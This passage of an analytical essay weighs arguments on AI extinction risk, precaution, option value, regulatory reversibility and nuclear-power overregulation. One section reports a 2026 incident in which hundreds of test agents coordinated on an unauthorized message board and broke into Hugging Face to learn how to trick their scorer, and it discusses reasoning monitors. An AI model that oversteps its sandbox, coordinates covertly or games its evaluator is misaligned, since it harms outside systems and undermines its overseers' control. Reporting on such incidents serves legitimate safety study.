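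Track records don't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the two answered different sets of questions, it would take about 100 million questions under a common scoring rule to show which was better. This exaggerates the difficulty, because if both answered the same questions, all about events with a probability below 1 percent, a rough calculation suggests that about 1,000 would be enough. But skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

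They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify the restriction to them, and it can't do that with a probability that nobody can explain. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help across a wide range of risks.

The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of justification would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments already act on rough estimates when they prepare for pandemics or limit emissions. Tokson also thinks forecasters have more evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. They can separately estimate the chances that someone builds AI far more capable than people, that it pursues the wrong goals, and that it then wipes people out. Each has partial precedents, such as AI that beats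 people at narrow tasks, AI that has misbehaved, and the many species that humans have driven to extinction.

Multiplying the parts gives a rough estimate. If the three probabilities are 60, 30 and 20 percent, the result is 3.6 percent. If each is really a third as high, the result is 0.13 percent. The gap between those results is about as large as the gap between the median expert and the typical skeptic, and it comes from errors that nobody could easily detect. The estimates therefore have a basis, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it is weak.

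However, the weak basis for these forecasts doesn't favor their policy over others. One reader of their essay asked how they could call the forecasts unreliable and still say that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk. That claim is also a forecast about extinction and needs the same kind of support.

They hint at what they would consider a low risk when they discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist while estimating the risk at 15 percent. They write that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a figure of roughly 0.015 percent. At that level, the expected loss is still 1.2 million people alive today. The $1.8 billion that funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026 would be worthwhile if it removed 1/300 of that risk.

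### Cowen and the "safe uncertainty fallacy"

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical new technology. His example is the printing press, whose effects nobody foresaw. It helped bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but Cowen would still choose to have it. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thinks that people who argue about the distant future talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt. He supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

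The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejects three. The first relies on a low base rate, since none of a hundred major inventions has killed everyone. But someone could instead count the times when a more intelligent human species appeared and, by his account, wiped out its predecessor. The second treats extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes and gives it a 1 percent chance, although anyone could lower that figure by dividing the harmless outcomes more finely. The third assumes that whatever nobody can prove has a probability of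 zero. As a counterexample, Alexander recalls doctors who saw no evidence early in 2020 that the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public to relax.

Cowen's claim may be true of each single scenario, but Wood's reply to More applies here too, because the probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe add up.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is no better. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. Three mutually exclusive causes of extinction would then get 50 percent each, for an impossible total of 150 percent. His estimate of 33 percent comes from thinking about AI rather than from this rule.

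A more sensible approach is to average the plausible estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Someone who can't decide whether the risk is 0.01 percent or 10 percent, and thinks both equally likely, should act as if it were about 5 percent. Even if the lower figure is 99 times as likely to be right, the average is 0.11 percent, or eleven times the lower figure. When the estimates are this far apart, averaging them usually gives a higher risk than the optimist's best guess.

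Cowen has a stronger argument that Alexander's three versions leave out. He writes that the world can't stay as it is, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending. Holding back on AI therefore leads to an unpredictable future too, so uncertainty can't count only against AI. This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty before going ahead, but it doesn't show that the two futures are equally dangerous, since people have lived through many wars and pandemics but never through the arrival of machines more capable than themselves.

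### "Big bang, low bar"

On a podcast described in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen said that people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power in response to a risk that is far from certain. Price, by contrast, thinks that dismissing the danger takes far more evidence than raising it does. He proposes the slogan "Big bang, low bar" for the principle that a worse disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present harms, but he sees no need to choose between the two.

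Price asks people who dismiss the risk whether they have allowed for the possibility that they are wrong. In the example with odds of 99 to 1, the small chance of being wrong accounts for about nine tenths of the total risk. So the optimist's confidence matters more than whether their best guess is 0.01 percent or lower.

People can use the principle to decide when to take a danger seriously, which might mean paying for research or testing, but not to decide when to stop building AI. That also depends on how much the benefits are worth and how much a stop would reduce the risk. And if the required probability keeps falling without limit as the disaster gets bigger, people would have to take the mugger's threat seriously too. Price partly avoids this by telling decision-makers to listen to experts, even when the message is unwelcome. No experts vouch for the mugger's threat, while many leading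 AI researchers take extinction seriously. Others don't, as Price acknowledges, so his advice gives decision-makers a reason to investigate the risk but doesn't show them how large it is.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman developed a formal argument for giving extra weight to catastrophes. It concerns the tail of a probability distribution, where the extreme outcomes lie. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, probability falls so quickly as outcomes get more extreme that an analyst can ignore the most extreme ones. In a fat-tailed distribution, it falls much more slowly.

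*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two distributions for how much the Earth would eventually warm if greenhouse gases doubled.

| Eventual warming | Probability with a fat tail | Probability with a thin tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| At least 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| At least 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| At least 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
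| At least 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions agree about moderate warming, where scientists have most of their evidence, so the evidence can't easily show which is right. But their probabilities differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C. Under the fat-tailed distribution, 12°C of warming is only about 7.5 times less likely than 6°C. If damage grows by more than a factor of 7.5 each time warming doubles, each further doubling adds more to the expected loss than the one before.

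In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman turned this into the dismal theorem. People can't learn much from limited experience about outcomes far outside it, and this uncertainty makes the tail fat. In his model, the value of an extra unit of consumption also grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these conditions, the expected value of saving one more unit for the future is infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't give a usable answer.

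To get a finite answer, Weitzman caps the loss with a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilization or nature as a whole. He presumes this parameter is very large. The right policy depends heavily on its value, which nobody has measured.

The economist William Nordhaus (2010) objects that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's risk aversion. Weitzman agrees that a fat tail isn't enough by itself, because it hardly matters if the losses from extreme warming are mild. In a standard climate model, for example, warming of 10°C would reduce output by only 19 percent. If it happened in 200 years, the economy would be 44 times its present size instead of 55 times, which is like growing at 1.9 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

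Losses from AI could be far worse, but if only living people count, they can't exceed the deaths of everyone alive, so the infinite result doesn't follow. An infinite value would be a poor guide anyway, because a society can't spend everything it has on AI, engineered pandemics and climate change at the same time. Weitzman's point about learning does apply to AI. Years of experience with weaker systems can't rule out an extreme outcome from much stronger ones, so the estimated probability shouldn't fall to nearly zero just because nothing terrible has happened yet.

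An optimist can add that AI might also have a small chance of enormous benefits. In Jones's model, this chance does little to justify the risk when gamma, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is above 1, unless people also live longer.

### Repeated risks of ruin

In a 2014 paper, *The Precautionary Principle*, the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argue that society should treat a risk differently from ordinary costs only when the harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, because they expect a reactor accident to stay local.

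Their main argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate. If each use of a technology has an independent probability *p* of destroying everything, the probability that it does so within *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each use carries a 1 percent chance of ruin, the total chance is about 10 percent after ten uses, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 500. A benefit from each use can't make up for this in the long run, because ruin ends all later benefits.

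A single 1 percent gamble still carries only a 1 percent risk. The accumulation of risk over repeated gambles matters most if every new generation of AI brings a fresh danger of about the same size. If developers learned enough to halve the risk with each generation, starting at 1 percent, the total would never exceed 2 percent.

Risks of ruin also accumulate without AI. Ord's figures for the other main dangers come to about 8 percent a century, which would compound to about 57 percent over ten centuries. A rule that forbids every risk of ruin therefore also forbids permanent stagnation, and the Kelly rule has the same problem. The argument is more useful for limiting how often society gambles than for deciding whether it should ever gamble.

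### Maximin for catastrophes only

Another approach is to apply maximin, the rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome, only to some catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended this version in 2006, building on the work of John Rawls. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

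Gardiner's rule applies when nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the person choosing cares little about the benefits lost by taking the safer option. The threat must also be realistic, which excludes the mugger. Optimists about AI will usually deny that people care little about its benefits. Someone with a fatal disease may care about them more than anything else. A short delay comes closer to meeting Gardiner's condition about lost benefits than a ban does, because most people would still get the benefits later.

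Sunstein (2020) is more doubtful. In *Maximin*, he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to lower well-being, but he finds it attractive in special cases, such as when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable. Suppose a government could prevent any of 1,000 possible catastrophes at great expense but couldn't estimate their probabilities. If it spent everything on the first few, it would have nothing left for disasters it knew were likely.

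In later writing that discusses AI, Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer roughly even without probabilities. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent.

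Sunstein also points out that people are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. They may be able to say that a risk is between 1 and 5 percent. If the break-even probability is 0.1 percent, both ends of that range lead to the same decision, so they need neither an exact estimate nor maximin. The decision is harder when the range includes the break-even probability, as 0.01 to 10 percent does.

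Tokson uses maximin to defend regulation of AI, including a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. But strict maximin doesn't support such a bill, because safety requirements may make extinction less likely but not impossible, so the worst case is the same with or without them. The real case for the bill is an expected-value argument that it would lower the probability of disaster enough to justify its drawbacks.

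Strict maximin clearly favors only measures that rule out the worst case completely. It ranks a permanent surveillance state, or a war that killed a billion people, above any chance of extinction from AI, as long as neither could itself lead to extinction. Gardiner's conditions avoid this conclusion because people care a great deal about what they would lose under those measures. With his conditions, though, maximin mostly recommends precautions whose burdens are small compared with the danger, and expected value already recommends many of those.

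Maximin also requires people to know what the worst outcome is. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list every event that frontier AI might cause, let alone give each one a probability. It proposes that analysts systematically invent plausible catastrophes, estimate the losses and probability of each, and repeat the process. The resulting numbers would still be guesses, but other people could examine the scenario behind each one.

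### What the record of AI forecasts shows

Recent forecasts give some evidence about how far to trust confident predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much.

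The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of doing so by the end of 2027. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

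These results concern capabilities, revenue and adoption, and none of them tests a forecast of catastrophe. They still weaken the argument that low estimates of extinction risk should be trusted because superforecasters made them. The superforecasters had the lowest median estimate of that risk in the 2022 tournament, and they have since been the furthest off about how fast AI would improve.

How much this should raise an estimate of the risk depends on the reasons behind the estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2050 and a 1 percent chance that it would then cause extinction, which makes the total risk 0.1 percent. Raising the first figure to 80 percent because progress has been so fast raises the total to 0.8 percent. Even certainty that superintelligence was coming would raise the total only to 1 percent, because Todd's evidence has little bearing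 on the second figure. The typical skeptic in the 2023 debate already gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Faster progress gives that skeptic less time to prepare, but it doesn't directly refute the belief that people would keep control.

Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that people and organizations change more slowly than AI capabilities do. That slowness is less reassuring about a catastrophe that wouldn't depend on businesses adopting AI, such as an attack with an engineered virus.

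Forecasters can at least learn from mistakes about capabilities. Todd had assumed that progress might return to its slower pace from before 2024, corrected this by the end of 2025, and made more accurate forecasts afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of capability milestones because people can check who was right. Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of its effects. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If later agents pass, anyone whose low estimate of catastrophic risk assumes that AI can't improve itself will have to raise that estimate.

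## Which mistake is harder to undo?

Critics of the optimists often argue that a government can repeal a bad rule but nobody can reverse an extinction. Economists have a theory of how much this difference should matter. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A society that preserves a valley can still flood it later, but it can't undo the flooding. If people are likely to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because people can still act on what they learn.

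### What a chance to learn is worth

Suppose safe AI would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 1 percent probability that AI is unsafe and would cause a loss of 2,000. Launching now has an expected value of

0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −0.2,

which is slightly worse than never launching.

Society could instead wait for one period and run tests. If AI is unsafe, the tests reveal this with probability *r*, and society cancels the launch. If they find nothing, society launches and gets one period of benefits instead of two. The expected value is

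0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × (1 − *r*) × 2,000 = 9.9 − 20(1 − *r*).

Waiting is worth 9.9 if the tests are perfect and −10.1 if they catch nothing, in which case society would do better not to launch at all. Waiting becomes the best plan once *r* passes about one half.

| Probability that AI is unsafe | Launch now | Wait, with tests that catch half of dangers | Wait, with tests that catch 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
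| 0.12% | 17.6 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 9.9 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | −0.2 | −0.1 | 7.9 |
| 2% | −20.4 | −10.2 | 5.8 |

Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't justify waiting. At the typical skeptic's risk estimate of 0.12 percent, even perfect tests would prevent an expected loss of only 2.4, while the delay would give up almost 10 in benefits. At 0.5 percent, the tests would have to catch 99.5 percent of dangers to justify the delay.

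But waiting can be right even when launching now is a good bet. If the benefits lasted for ten periods instead of two, launching now at a 1 percent risk would be worth 79. Waiting one period would be worth 69.1 + 20*r*, which is better once *r* passes about one half, because the delay forfeits only one period of benefits. An optimist who shows that AI's benefits exceed its risks has shown that society shouldn't give AI up, but must still show that launching today is better than waiting.

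### Slower adoption when there is no way back

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some of the sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might not be able to get rid of language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

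Society begins with a probability *μ* (mu) that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of *λ* (lambda) a year, so every year without a disaster is a little good news. A sector should switch when the extra output from the new technology exceeds

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*,

where *η* is the probability that the sector can't switch back and *L* is what it would then lose.

In the main illustration, the probability of a disaster, *μ*, starts at 20 percent, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8 percent. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, and most of the switching comes late. By the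 model's formula, only about 3 percent of sectors should have switched after 20 years.

If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because a more capable technology does more damage. Faster growth also makes later benefits larger, so society loses relatively little by waiting for them. This result depends on the damage being greater than what the technology produces, and when the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

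In the model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

An optimist can object to the starting probability. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled a 10 percent survey estimate of existential risk to include lesser disasters, such as disinformation that harms democracy. With a starting probability of 2 percent, I get full adoption in about 14 years from the same formula, which is still gradual but a much weaker case for delay.

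A deeper objection is to the model's assumption that society finds out about the danger at the same pace whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption on the grounds that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave to future work the case in which people learn about the danger by using the technology, which many optimists think is true of AI.

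### Learning by going ahead

If the dangers of AI appear only when people use it, people learn little from a halt and *r* is low. With an *r* of 0.2, waiting and then launching is worth −6.1 in the two-period example. Waiting also achieves little in Bostrom's timing model when safety work is slow. Optimists propose going ahead in steps instead and correcting mistakes along the way.

In 2024, LeCun said that calling for urgent work on how to control superintelligence was like calling in 1925 for urgent work on how to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers couldn't have made jet airliners safe before anyone had invented the turbojet. They made them safe later, through decades of small improvements, and LeCun expects AI to become safe the same way.

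But engineers could learn from plane crashes because each destroyed only one plane. In Wood's terms, the crashes caused harm rather than ruin. The comparison holds for AI only as long as its failures stay that small.

Staged release is a way to keep mistakes small. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, and looked for signs of misuse before releasing each larger size, which gave it a chance to stop. Once it had published the full model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it could not withdraw the model, because nobody can recall weights that others have copied. A company that keeps its models' weights on its own servers can still withdraw a model, unless someone has stolen the weights.

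In the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, Gans proposes a compromise of running more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, and making adoption easier to reverse. Gans calls the choice between AI and no AI a false dilemma, though it can seem to be the only choice because unintended effects are hard to reverse. The compromise answers Acemoglu and Lensman better than going ahead does, because it raises *r* without a full launch. It works for extinction risk only if a small experiment would reveal the danger and the experiment itself is safe.

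Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience instead. In their 2025 essay, they argue that policies designed to keep AI in a few hands create single points of failure, since one leak or theft defeats them. They prefer defenses that help no matter who has the technology, such as better computer security and incident reporting. In the two-period example, resilience lowers the loss rather than the probability. If it cut the loss from 2,000 to 1,000, launching now at a 1 percent risk would be worth 9.8 instead of −0.2. But resilience does not help against extinction itself.

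Course correction also requires a warning that people survive, and someone has to notice it and fix the cause before the next failure. If each of these three steps has an 80 percent chance, all three happen about 51 percent of the time, barely above the threshold in the example.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be solving cybersecurity problems without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

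OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. They were also mistaken about the scorer, which didn't make the check they were trying to get around, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

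Optimists can point out that people caught the problem and responded. In its first statement, OpenAI said that Hugging Face's own security team had detected and stopped the activity on its systems, with help from AI agents. This is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on some training of models intended for release and put its largest planned run of that type on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also began rewriting its main safety document.

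Some of the fixes were fairly simple. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

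The timeline supports the critics. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July, security staff rebuilt a system that the agents had disrupted, which happened to erase the board. The people in charge of the response didn't understand what the board meant, so the tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had made a new one. The main intrusion into Hugging Face began on July 11. OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own agents until July 20.

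The attack was a warning that people survived, but OpenAI was slow to recognize it and at first removed a symptom instead of the cause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that a similar failure could have hit a bank or a hospital. Nine days was soon enough to deal with stolen data, but it might not be soon enough for an AI that could copy itself widely or help release a pathogen. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

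Other companies had missed warnings too. According to Axios, it was only after OpenAI's disclosure that Anthropic reported that its own models had breached real systems during tests. OpenAI's new safeguards are also less certain to work than its account suggests. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the effectiveness of its safeguards or its planned fixes.

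The incident also complicates the claim that people learn only through deployment. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, so developers learned a great deal without releasing it. But they had to run it, and running it caused the harm. A ban on releasing new models would not have prevented the attack. Halting their training would have, but OpenAI would then have learned none of this.

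### When a restriction outlives its purpose

The optimists' other answer is that restrictions can be hard to undo as well. Governments do repeal rules, but a rule often creates a group that wants to keep it. In 1975, the economist Gordon Tullock gave the example of taxi licenses. When a city limits the number of taxis, later drivers pay a high price for a license. Those drivers earn no unusual profit, but they would lose their investment if the city lifted the limit, so they fight to keep it. AI rules could similarly create firms that sell compliance services, and established developers might welcome requirements that new competitors can't afford.

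An industry may also fail to return after a rule is repealed, because its engineers have found other work and its suppliers have closed. Sometimes the prospect of a rule is enough to discourage innovation. In a paper on how fast society should adopt AI, Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent once an extension of product liability became possible.

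A pause that lasts until AI is proven safe might also never end, and so become a ban that nobody chose. The people who would have benefited from AI are unlikely to organize against the pause, because patients can't know which cures AI would have produced.

Even a modest chance that a pause outlasts its purpose can change the decision. In the ten-period example, with tests that catch 90 percent of dangers, a one-period pause is worth 87.1 and launching now is worth 79. Launching now is better if the pause has more than about a 9 percent chance of becoming permanent. If the pause could last at most three extra periods, the chance of that overrun would have to exceed about 27 percent. Optimists therefore need to say how likely a pause is to outlast its purpose and how long they expect a mistaken pause to last.

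Repealing a ban can't bring back people who died of a disease that AI would have cured, and someone aged 80 would almost certainly not live to see the end of a thirty-year pause. That is a weakness in the critics' slogan. But if AI would avert a tenth of deaths, a mistaken ban would have to last about 1,300 years at the 2025 death rate to lead to as many deaths as the extinction of everyone now alive.

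Allowing AI development creates interest groups too. AI companies, their investors and the businesses that depend on them would resist a later restriction, probably with more money than any group that profits from a pause. Gans makes a related point about social media, which is now so widespread that governments have no simple way to deal with its possible harm to children. Political lock-in is therefore a reason to be careful about both errors and doesn't clearly favor going ahead.

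Some research pauses have ended. In January 2012, scientists who were making bird flu more transmissible announced a 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017, after adopting a new review process. But these pauses affected a small number of laboratories, and a worldwide halt to frontier AI would need a much larger system of enforcement.

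### How easily can lawmakers reverse a rule?

The European Union recently postponed part of its AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and it became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline. According to the law firm White & Case (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), these duties now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028, a delay of 12 months.

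One reason was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards only in October 2026, and most of the others were still unfinished.

This is some evidence for the critics, since lawmakers took only about eight months to postpone duties that companies weren't ready for. But postponing a duty is much easier than repealing one. Few people depended on these duties because they hadn't started, and the missing standards gave both supporters and opponents of the Act a reason to wait.

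The amendments also changed the law's substance less than its dates. They gave smaller companies some relief and reduced overlap with other product rules, but White & Case concludes that they don't materially reduce the work required for high-risk systems. The amendments added prohibitions, including one on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave the EU's AI Office more power. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

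The Act's chapter on general-purpose models is more relevant to catastrophic risk. It has applied since August 2025, and the delay doesn't cover it. If one of the chapter's duties proves harmful after companies have spent years complying with it, Europe's response will be a better test of whether it can undo a mistake.

Lawmakers can make reversal easier by including a sunset clause, under which a rule expires on a set date unless they renew it. Supporters of a pause then have to win a new vote to keep it, instead of opponents having to win one to end it. The US ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, expired in 2004. Congress made most of its temporary post-2001 surveillance powers permanent, but the remaining three lapsed in 2020.

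A sunset clause makes a permanent pause less likely without ruling it out. But the pause could also expire during a political deadlock while AI was still unsafe. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by setting the expiry date well after they expect the results of safety tests, and by requiring a vote on those results before the pause ends.

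## What do past cases of overregulation show?

Optimists often point to technologies that frightened people and would have saved lives if governments had not restricted them. Critics point to products that stayed on sale for decades after the first warnings. Both sets of examples include real disasters, but it is harder to say how much we can learn about AI from either set.

### Nuclear power

Aaronson thinks "constantly" about the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, sure that they were saving the world from meltdowns and radioactive waste. In Aaronson's account, they tied the industry up in bureaucracy and drove up its costs, which forced countries to burn more fossil fuel and helped create today's climate crisis. One reader replied that the activists could not have foreseen this, because they probably expected fossil fuels to run out soon anyway.

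There is good evidence that replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels kills people. The NASA climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated how many people would have died if fossil fuels had replaced nuclear power worldwide from 1971 to 2009. Discover's *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (2013) gives their estimate as 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, compared with 4,900 deaths that they attributed to nuclear power. Their upper estimate was over 7.5 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*. But these figures cover only the plants that countries built, so they don't measure how many deaths lighter regulation might have prevented by allowing more plants.

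Construction of nuclear plants slowed sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, mostly in democracies. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) calculate that the world has 389 fewer plants than it would have had if the earlier trend had continued. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes this figure. Makarin, Qian and Wang also calculate that the extra air pollution has led to the loss of 318 million years of life.

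Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take their second number, the years of life lost because nuclear plants were not built, literally. A comparison with the NASA estimate supports the warning. By that estimate, the world's roughly 440 working reactors have prevented 1.8 million deaths. If each death would have cost 30 years of life, the total is 54 million years, about a sixth of what Makarin and colleagues attribute to a somewhat smaller number of missing plants. Their method also assumes that the boom in plant construction would have continued without Chernobyl.

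It is less clear that excessive caution caused the slowdown. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner point out that American utilities were already retreating from nuclear power before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished projects and canceled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had expected.

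Regulation helped raise the cost of nuclear plants, so high costs don't clear regulators of blame. Makarin and colleagues describe officials who added new requirements while plants were under construction. The expected cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, while recent Chinese reactors cost about $2 billion each. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics. This suggests that local opposition raised nuclear costs, though those states may differ in other ways.

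Some of the opposition also came from competitors. After Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, and British politicians sponsored by the mining unions made more speeches against it.

### Closing reactors in Germany and Japan

Sudden closures give better evidence than a gradual slowdown. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately and two more by 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) uses hourly data to predict what each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. It finds that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70 percent of that cost came from deaths due to air pollution,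 about 1,100 a year according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published version of the paper uses data up to 2019 and gives a lower estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Deschenes (2022) reports the same range in *Out of phase*.

The closures could still have been worthwhile if they had prevented a bad enough accident. The world's reactors have run for a combined of roughly 20,000 years, with two accidents of the highest severity. At that rate, ten reactors have about a 0.1 percent chance of such an accident each year. For the closures to break even, an accident would have to cost between €3 trillion and €8 trillion, while Germany's economy produces a little over €4 trillion a year. Jarvis and colleagues (2022) likewise conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger to think the phase-out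 worth its cost. Their study doesn't show whether Germany should have built more reactors, because running an existing reactor is far cheaper than building a new one.

Japan stopped all its nuclear power production within 14 months of the 2011 Fukushima accident. Electricity prices then rose by 38 percent in Tokyo but by only about 15 percent in regions that had used little nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used this difference to estimate the effect on deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities. It found that people cut back on heating where prices rose more, and estimated that at least 1,280 more people died as a result from 2011 to 2014, mainly in very cold weather. These cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if the effect was the same elsewhere.

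Neidell and colleagues compare this with the deaths from the accident itself: 1,232 from the evacuation, according to a newspaper's interviews with local authorities, and a projected 130 from radiation. But closing other reactors could not have prevented those deaths. The relevant comparison is with the deaths that later accidents at the closed reactors would have caused, which nobody can observe. The abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), leaves out the comparison with the accident.

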